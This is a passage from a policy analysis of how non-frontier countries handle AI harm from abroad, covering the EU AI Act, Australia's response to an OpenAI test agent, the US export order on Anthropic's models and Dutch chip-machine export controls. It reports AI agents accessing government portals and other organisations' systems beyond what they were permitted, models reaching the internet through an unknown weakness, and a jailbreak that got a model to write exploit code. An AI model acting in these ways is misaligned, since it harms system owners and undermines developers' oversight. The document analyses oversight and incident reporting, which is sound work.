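The law imposes the same duties on American and Chinese companies, and Arab48 reports that the August requests went to Chinese companies too. But enforcement differs, as Italy's cases against OpenAI and DeepSeek showed. Even the threat of losing the whole EU market puts little pressure on a company that gives its models away. The objection that American companies carry more of the burden is therefore probably right.

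The burden looks small, however. If the Act delayed each American release by a week, that would be roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the four to seven months by which American models lead Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. The delay would also affect release rather than research, because a company can keep using a model internally while it finishes the European paperwork. The Act therefore hardly slows American developers in their race with China, but for the same reason it leaves Europeans exposed to unreleased models.

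## Australia: harm from an AI agent tested abroad

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The EU AI Act barely covers this kind of harm, because it came from a test inside an AI company. No Australian was using the agent, so the whole incident counts as harm from abroad (X). The damage was small, but the public record is unusually detailed, so it is possible to check what different national rules would have changed.

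### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This happened in the late morning of 18 June in California, which was before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, so published dates differ by a day.

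The agent obtained aggregate health statistics, the names of internal files, and parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reported that Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University saw the incident as a possible significant escalation from earlier ones. The two views are compatible, because little was lost, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this may be the first time an AI agent has hacked a government website.

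OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, through a public inbox for security tips, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement became public in Australia on 24 September.

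| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| Services Australia had the email but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knew but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI said it had spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government did not rush to inform the public either. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

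A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have shared partial information sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. In September, Marles had said that the agents' visits to three other sites looked entirely normal.

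Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models live during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said this had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another unauthorised access. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests that most of the 84 days were avoidable.

Agents from other companies also reached outside organisations during tests in 2026. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to bzh.life. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three outside organisations after testers gave them internet access by mistake, according to Sibenco. Meta later made a similar admission, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about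 AI from the Hugging Face incident*. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour. The November open letter to EU leaders says that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, but Uuk's summary of the letter names none of them, and the European Commission was still asking for details that month.

### Five rules that Australia could have had

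The table shows what each of five rules would probably have done if it had been in force before June 2026.

| Rule | Would it have prevented the breach? | Would it have shortened the 84 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on frontier development in Australia | No | No |
| Ban on using OpenAI's products in Australia | No | No |
| Safety conditions for companies selling in Australia | Possibly, if they covered tests abroad and OpenAI complied | Possibly, on the same conditions |
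| Duty to report within 72 hours of discovery | No | Yes, by 27 days |
| Better protection of government systems | Probably | Yes, if staff had detected the intrusion themselves |

Australia has no frontier developer, so an Australian ban on frontier development would not have affected OpenAI's test. Key Australian cybersecurity agencies have instead called for the government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, so that it gains "access and influence" over leading systems. Some of the harm that now comes from abroad would then come from domestic development, which Australian law can regulate directly. But a company could train a model in Sydney and still test its agents in California. Australia would gain some control over the work that moved, and would take on new risks of accidents and theft at home.

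A ban on local use, like Italy's block on ChatGPT, doesn't stop a model run abroad from reaching local websites. It might also have slowed the response. On 16 September the Australian Signals Directorate asked OpenAI's Australian team for an explanation, and a company that could not sell in the country would have little reason to keep a team there. The agency's advice had a similar gap. On 11 August, the day OpenAI found the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a human approve what they do. This is sensible for anyone who runs an agent, but it did not apply to Services Australia, which was not running this one.

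### Conditions on companies that sell in Australia

Conditions on market access are more promising. On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, enforced by a new regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. If the final law keeps the wording about every stage, the duties would cover tests of unreleased models, which the EU AI Act mostly leaves out.

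Such a rule could have prevented or shortened the breach if it had required live monitoring of agents under test. OpenAI says its new alarm goes off when a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Independent evaluation would have helped less, because the agent did its damage during an evaluation. More tests without better containment would create more opportunities for similar accidents.

OpenAI might not have complied with the rule for Australia's sake. Australia has about 27 million people, roughly 6 per cent of the EU's population, so its threat to close its market is much weaker than the EU's. The rule would therefore need to be easy for developers to follow, because a burdensome one might lead a company to delay its products in Australia instead. A requirement for live monitoring may be easy enough, since OpenAI now does it already.

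The government is also considering criminal law, which doesn't depend on the size of the market. A rapid review of the incident recommended that it consider making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government will accept all the review's recommendations.

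Existing law seems poorly suited to the case. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but the police evidence it describes doesn't show this. The federal police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A new offence would settle whether a company is responsible when its agent breaks into a computer without any employee intending it. Australian courts would still struggle to punish staff in San Francisco, so the offence would work best against a company with money or offices in Australia.

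### What a reporting duty could do

A duty to report starts to operate only after somebody notices an incident. Suppose that Australia had copied the 72-hour deadline that EU privacy law sets for reporting data breaches. OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, and the delay would have been

54 + 3 = 57 days

instead of 84. If Services Australia had then worked at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline on 19 August instead of 15 September. The agent's visit was long over, but the weakness it had found remained open to anyone else. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that AI had cut the time between the detection of a weakness and an attack that exploits it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. If that is even roughly right, 27 days of earlier warning are valuable, and 72 hours is still a slow deadline.

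The other 54 days passed because OpenAI was not looking. A reporting duty alone could make this worse, since a company that never looks has nothing to report. The law would also need to require monitoring, most of which only the developer can do. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said its search for past incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated chips and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. An Australian regulator could not do that search itself, even if it had the money, because the records belong to the company.

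Harsh penalties could also discourage companies from looking for harm or reporting it. Head Topics says the Australian plan is expected to give some protection to companies that report in time, which may deal with this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which is a light burden for them compared with rules on what they may build.

A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. OpenAI chose a poor address, but the nine-day delay after its email was a failure of the government's own procedures. A national audit found that Services Australia had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. A single national contact point with staff on duty all day could remove most of that delay, and OpenAI would only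 need to email the right address.

### Protection of government systems

Of the five measures, only stronger protection of the portal could probably have prevented the breach without any change at OpenAI. The portal was dated, and Kwon described the intrusion as "not super-sophisticated". Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. If officials had moved the data before June, it would have been much harder for the agent to reach.

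A government that spent money on security because of the Medicare case would also reduce harm from ordinary criminals. Cyprus Mail lists seven large Australian data breaches since 2022, including one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed information about 12.9 million people. It does not attribute any of them to an AI agent, and all seven did far more damage than OpenAI's breach did.

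But protecting one website would not have been enough. The agent had already moved from the Institute of Health and Welfare to Services Australia after a refusal, and if the Medicare portal had been closed to it, it might have tried a third site. Protection depends largely on the weakest system that holds something the agent is looking for. Good security can also fail. According to Sibenco, OpenAI's models got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown weakness before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Local protection therefore lowers exposure to careless tests and criminals, but offers less against the most capable models, which are the ones likely to find new weaknesses.

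### Rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Australia was not unusual in having no suitable rule. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions in the same position: nineteen countries or territories and the EU. Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses and abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too. AI models helped to extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

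They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The gap is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions on it, only six are binding, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. According to the survey, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Korea may be an exception, because Schwab and colleagues also list Article 30 of its 2025 framework law among the binding provisions that apply to whoever built the model.

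Rules on incident reporting are even weaker. Eight jurisdictions impose no duty to report serious incidents: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany impose only the duties under EU law. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident, although the sample omits the United States, where California imposes one.

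Australia has 45 provisions, the most outside the EU, but only two concern incident reporting, and the binding ones apply only to particular sectors. New South Wales has detailed rules for AI that its own agencies use, including a check on whether a system can be shut down without resistance. Those rules did not apply to OpenAI's agent, because no agency had chosen to use it. Most rules in the survey likewise apply only to companies and public bodies that use AI, and in the Medicare case nobody in Australia was using any.

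The definition of a serious incident creates another gap. Schwab and colleagues use the OECD's definition, which requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The Medicare breach probably meets none of these conditions, so OpenAI might not have had to report it even under a strict duty that used this definition. Many countries also rely on existing reporting systems for privacy breaches or failures of financial services. These would have missed the case too, since the agent seems to have taken no personal data and interrupted no service. A country that wants early warning has to require reports of minor incidents and near misses, but no jurisdiction in the survey makes reporting near misses mandatory.

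These figures describe legal texts. The survey is a working paper, and its researchers did not observe whether companies file reports or whether regulators act on them. The texts can also understate how much force a rule has in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, even though it isn't binding. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for other countries. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The data end on 30 July, before Australia knew about the breach.

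### What a country can do without an agreement

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close several of these gaps on their own. They present this as a judgement that goes beyond their data, but most of their suggestions need only a change in domestic law.

One option is to give evaluation bodies some power. Eleven jurisdictions have set up an AI safety institute or something similar, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Australia's institute can test a model and advise ministers, but it can't make a developer change anything. It also seems to have had no guaranteed place in the government's response, since Services Australia had not contacted it when the minister's office asked on 19 September. A power to demand information from developers would be a modest start, though it would work only on companies with some reason to obey Australian law.

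Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Japan's 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets and to test again after a major update. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, but a government could use the same method to ask how a supplier monitors agents during internal tests. This is easier than regulating the whole market, because the government can buy from someone else if a supplier refuses.

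A smaller country might also rely on the EU for enforcement. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a government could keep a database of serious incidents, using the same categories of harm as the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office. Australian evidence could then support action in a much larger market. However, the EU would still set the priorities, and its law may not cover accidents during internal tests.

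No country in the survey has a body whose job is to combine reports from different developers and look for patterns. OpenAI has contacted more than 100 organisations, and each may know only about its own case. A national office could collect reports of incidents in its own country, including those at state level, but it would need help from the developers or other governments to do the same worldwide.

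Schwab and colleagues say an enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a description of what must be reported, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Only three provisions in their sample state both a deadline and a consequence, two in the EU and one in Brazil's court system. Australia's November plan names the government as the recipient and promises "significant penalties", but it sets no deadline more specific than "rapidly" and does not define an incident. The review recommended considering a fixed time limit and protections for people who report near misses. Writing both into the law would supply most of what the plan lacks. In September the government hoped to introduce bills by the end of 2026 and pass them early in 2027.

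## The US export order of June 2026: losing access to foreign models

Australia had no way to stop a careless test in California, but the US government has far more power over American developers. On 12 June 2026, six days before the Medicare breach, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide the same evening.

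Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and its ability to find weaknesses in software would also help attackers. It went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix such weaknesses.

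Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and would not describe the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

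The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff. But the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

### The stated reason and the conditions

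The reason given in the letter was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This is consistent with the jailbreak if a foreign agency could have used it to get Mythos 5's abilities out of Fable 5.

Anthropic's later tests suggest that this technique could not do that. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* mentions an unconfirmed report that a Chinese group had already reached the model, which,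 if true, gave the government a better reason for the order than the jailbreak did.

The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated online access to a model as an export, and had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggesting it was not one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, when the order applied to every foreigner. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

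On 26 June the department let approved American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to the letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models.

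Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more requests that are harmless. It promised the US government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. The European Commission had no comparable agreement with Anthropic and had no power to demand access to models until August.

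### Who lost access

After the shutdown, some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an older version called Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg story.

| User | Until 30 June | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The public, in any country | Lost Fable 5 | Fable 5 back on 1 July |
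| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 back from 26 June | Kept Mythos 5 |
| Some early testers | Kept Mythos Preview | Not reported |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offer of access to Mythos on hold | Testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |

ENISA seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a working account, although Constantin's article describes the agency as "cut off". According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate terms, and a meeting between ENISA and Anthropic was still to come when the order arrived.

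The order explains only part of ENISA's wait, since it was in force for just 18 of the 93 days between the release of Mythos 5 and the Commission's confirmation that ENISA had access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports months of wrangling over the nature and scope of that access. Some of the wrangling may also have been about American approval, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign partners after the order ended.

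Britain did no better, despite its close ties with Washington. Its government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to an unnamed source in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. In September, however, it did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA did not have that version either. Nobody has shown that the June order caused this, but the lack of access does mean that outside testers depend on decisions made in America.

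### What a host state can do

The US order briefly reduced both harm from use at home (U) and harm from abroad (X) for every country. No regulator outside the United States has removed a frontier model worldwide. Italy's 2023 order removed ChatGPT only from Italy, and the strongest order under the EU AI Act would remove a model only from the EU.

The benefit to other countries was largely an accident. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept both models and everyone else would have lost them. A criminal in Ohio could still have used Fable 5 to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's staff could not have used it to look for weaknesses. Developers now have a good reason to build nationality checks, so a second order might not protect foreigners in the same way.

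A fast shutdown also achieves little if it is short. Suppose that the two models caused a tenth of the 98 units of U and X in the earlier example, or 9.8 units a year, and that nobody switched to another model. A shutdown of 19 days then removes

9.8 × 19 / 365 = 0.5 units

Development continued in the meantime. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting a model around its release does not slow frontier development. The order did affect internal use somewhat, because Anthropic's foreign employees could not work with the models for two weeks. The EU AI Act has so far done less about internal use.

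The conditions could matter for longer than the shutdown did. If American officials find a dangerous flaw before a release and Anthropic fixes it, users in every country benefit. But other governments cannot count on this benefit. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the White House had set up a voluntary process for new models only ten days before the export order, and Chatham House describes American policy since then as volatile.

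### Whether defenders were worse off

Many security experts thought the order helped attackers. More than 100 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported their argument that attackers would keep other tools while defenders lost the best one, which would amount to the "unilateral disarmament" of Western defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reported that losing access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

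Export controls have caused this kind of damage before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement between states, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report security weaknesses or respond to attacks, and exempting them took years of negotiation, according to a participant in those talks writing for the company Luta Security.

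However, the signatories also said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do similar work, which partly undermines their argument. If those models could, defenders still had good tools that June, and losing Fable 5 did them little harm. Zack Korman, the co-founder of a security start-up, made a related criticism in SC Media, saying that most defenders had never had Mythos because Project Glasswing was so exclusive. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. Such limited access also makes it hard to believe the claim in IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) that many European research institutions had already built the two models into their work.

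It is also unclear whether attackers kept anything that defenders lost. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few unauthorised users had been using Mythos since April. But the models run on servers that Anthropic controls, so switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone would have cut off intruders too. Intruders might have kept access to Mythos Preview, which stayed on for some testers. A hostile government might also have an equally strong model of its own. The signatories thought China probably had unpublished capabilities, but they could not show it.

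The loss of access is well documented, but the harm from it is inferred. There seems to be no public case of an attack in those weeks that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have prevented.

The inference is more convincing for long delays. A defender who gets a model before attackers do can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. If Chinese open-weight models trail by 4–7 months on cyber tasks, almost anyone could get a model as capable as Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after its release, so its head start shrank from 4–7 months to 1–4 months. The 18-day order accounts for about a fifth of that loss. The head start may be even smaller, since Mythos Preview had shown similar abilities in April.

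Other suppliers filled some of the gap. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. But a second American supplier helps Europe much less in a dispute with Washington than in a dispute with one company. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in late June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

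### Whether a region needs its own frontier models

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes European researchers who agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that the United States could switch off its models at any time, so Europe must develop and run capable ones itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a reference to the European aircraft maker, with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing.

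Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. This would cost much less than building a rival, but a company can honour such a contract only if its government allows it. Anthropic had already made ENISA an offer when the order arrived. For this reason, analysts at the University of Surrey recommend guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. The reported British refusal suggests that friendly relations alone won't secure such a guarantee, which supports Röttger's case for trade threats.

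How much Europe needs to threaten depends partly on why it lost access. The law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That seems right, because the order treated all foreigners alike and affected American users too. If the next order also comes from a security worry, a prior agreement on how European agencies store and use a model might be enough to exempt them. The G7 countries discussed a scheme of this kind for "trusted partners" in June. It would not help countries outside the group, or Europe if Washington wanted to put pressure on it.

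Anton Leicht, who opposes regulating frontier developers from outside, and Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued for a third position, that middle powers should concentrate on adopting foreign models well. Adoption brings many of the benefits of AI without the cost or danger of training frontier models. But a cut-off does more harm once hospitals, banks and factories rely on the models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned in The Decoder that losing strong AI during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy.

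Leicht later proposed that allied countries build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or about 44 per cent of all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. It is enough for a serious attempt, since one year's money would buy about 25 to 40 clusters of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion per cluster, before paying for staff and power plants.

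A much smaller project might be worse than none. A European model that lagged as far as Mistral's did in late 2025 would probably give defenders less than the free Chinese open-weight models. It would still be useful if defenders did not trust Chinese models, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing them. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks companies may well stop, and wants Europe to have several providers of its own.

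In the meantime, a government can keep copies of the best open-weight models on its own computers, where no foreign order can switch them off. The AI Office's experts considered non-frontier models an imperfect substitute, so these copies would be only an emergency reserve. According to Techzine, the Commission plans to have a secure platform for testing advanced models by the end of 2026, but it would be of limited use without access to the newest models.

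### Whether building would make a region safer

A successful project would raise harm from development at home (H), which is probably small in Europe today. Suppose that nine equally dangerous foreign developers cause the 90 units of X in the earlier example, and that Europe adds a tenth. H rises by 10 units, or by only 5 if strict European rules make the new developer half as dangerous as the others. With the stricter rules, the project makes Europe safer only if it also reduces harm from abroad by more than 5 units, or about 5.6 per cent. If the new competition leads foreign developers to rush, raising X by 3 per cent, the required reduction rises to 7.7 units, or about 8.6 per cent.

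Nobody seems to have measured whether another developer would speed up the race. A close rival gives the leaders less time to test a model before someone else releases one. But a European project would mostly use chips that American companies would otherwise have bought, which could slow the leaders slightly. The project could therefore speed up the race or slow it down, but the extra risk of accidents and theft is much harder to avoid.

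The June order is the best argument for building frontier AI in Europe. A government with a frontier developer on its territory can stop a model within hours, test it before release and question the people who made it. Europe cannot do this to any frontier developer now. But hosting one company gives a government control over only that company, so a European project would make the new developer safer and do little about the nine others. For example, it would not have let the EU stop OpenAI's test on the Medicare portal.

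The project would have to reduce harm from abroad in other ways. It would train people in how frontier models work, and they could help defend European networks. Europe could get some of this expertise more cheaply by copying Britain's institute, though such an institute needs continued access to foreign models. The project would also strengthen Europe's position in negotiations over restraint, but only if it came close enough to the frontier to worry the other parties.

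Building frontier models helps Europe most against dependence on foreign ones. If another government threatened to withdraw its models during a trade dispute or a war, a Europe with comparable models could refuse its demands. It would still need foreign chips to build its next model, but the chips already in European data centres would keep working. The case for building is much weaker against cyberattacks and AI that escapes control. A small part of $125 billion a year could pay for a lot of ordinary security work without creating another frontier laboratory to protect.

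## The Netherlands: licences for chip-making machines

Europe needs foreign chips for its data centres, but making advanced AI chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and requires export licences for many of ASML's older machines. The Netherlands therefore has some control over the computing power that all frontier developers use, even though it has no frontier developer of its own.

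### From machine to data centre

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so more circuitry fits on each chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by printing the same layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips.

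ASML sells most of its EUV machines to a few chip manufacturers. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, according to Negele and colleagues. TSMC makes chips that companies such as Nvidia design, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that goes with them. Server makers assemble the parts into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres. The main exception is Huawei, whose AI chips are made on DUV machines by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

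EUV machines are very hard to copy. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, and Japan's Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to build a rival machine and failed. In the earlier formula, the Netherlands' share (s) of EUV production is nearly 100 per cent, and relocation (r) is close to zero for at least some years, because a buyer who can't get a Dutch licence has no other supplier. For frontier models, Europe's share is low and relocation is high.

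### How long a cut-off would take

A ban on new EUV machines would slow the growth of the world's computing power, but not reduce it. Existing chips would keep running, and factories would keep making new ones with the machines they already have.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much, so the table gives a rough one. It assumes that AI computing power would otherwise keep growing 3.3-fold a year, which means factories now add chips at a rate of about 1.2 times the existing stock per year. Today's stock is set to 1, and time is counted from when the last machines delivered before the ban are running.

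| Scenario | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Ban, but output from existing machines doubles each year | 2.7 (2 months behind) | 6.2 (6 months behind) |
| Ban, and output stays flat | 2.2 (4 months behind) | 3.4 (12 months behind) |
| Ban, no servicing, and output halves after 15 months | 2.2 (4 months behind) | 2.9 (13 months behind) |

Assuming flat output is probably too pessimistic, because designers keep getting more computing power out of each wafer and factories could switch machines from phone chips to AI chips. The scenario in which output doubles allows for this, although the rate is a guess. AI progress would also slow less than growth in computing power, because developers keep improving their methods.

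The last row matters because ASML's engineers maintain the machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without this maintenance of DUV machines, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. EUV machines are more complicated and might deteriorate sooner. Losing maintenance would not affect the chips already in data centres.

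### The Dutch rules since 2019

The Dutch government made its first restriction by not renewing ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and the machine stayed in the Netherlands. American officials had looked for a way to block the sale themselves but found none, according to NL Times, so they turned to the Dutch government. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes lobbying by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and a classified intelligence report that White House officials shared with the Dutch prime minister.

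On 1 September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines and some other chip-making equipment. A year later it added two older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. This second step was partly a transfer of authority from the American government to the Dutch one rather than a further tightening. American rules already covered some sales of these models, and according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead.

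The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment on 1 April 2025. The Dutch government's announcement, *Klever* (2025), stresses that the rules cover exports to every country outside the EU and are not an export ban, and that officials decide case by case. In November 2025 the EU added lithography and other chip-making equipment to its common list of goods that need an export licence, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission's delegated Regulation updating Annex I*. The EU added more chip-making equipment in November 2026.

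### American pressure and Dutch aims

The Dutch government has usually acted after American officials asked it to. The 2023 rules came out of a deal that January between the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, according to IET, a British engineering institution. Later that year the government partly withdrew a licence to export two advanced DUV models, which affected a few customers in China. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that this, too, followed American pressure. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

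But Schoof also said that the two countries were "aligned" on China, and the Dutch government has not agreed to everything the US has asked for. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging it to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines already in China. More than two years later, members of the US Congress were still trying to stop ASML from doing so.

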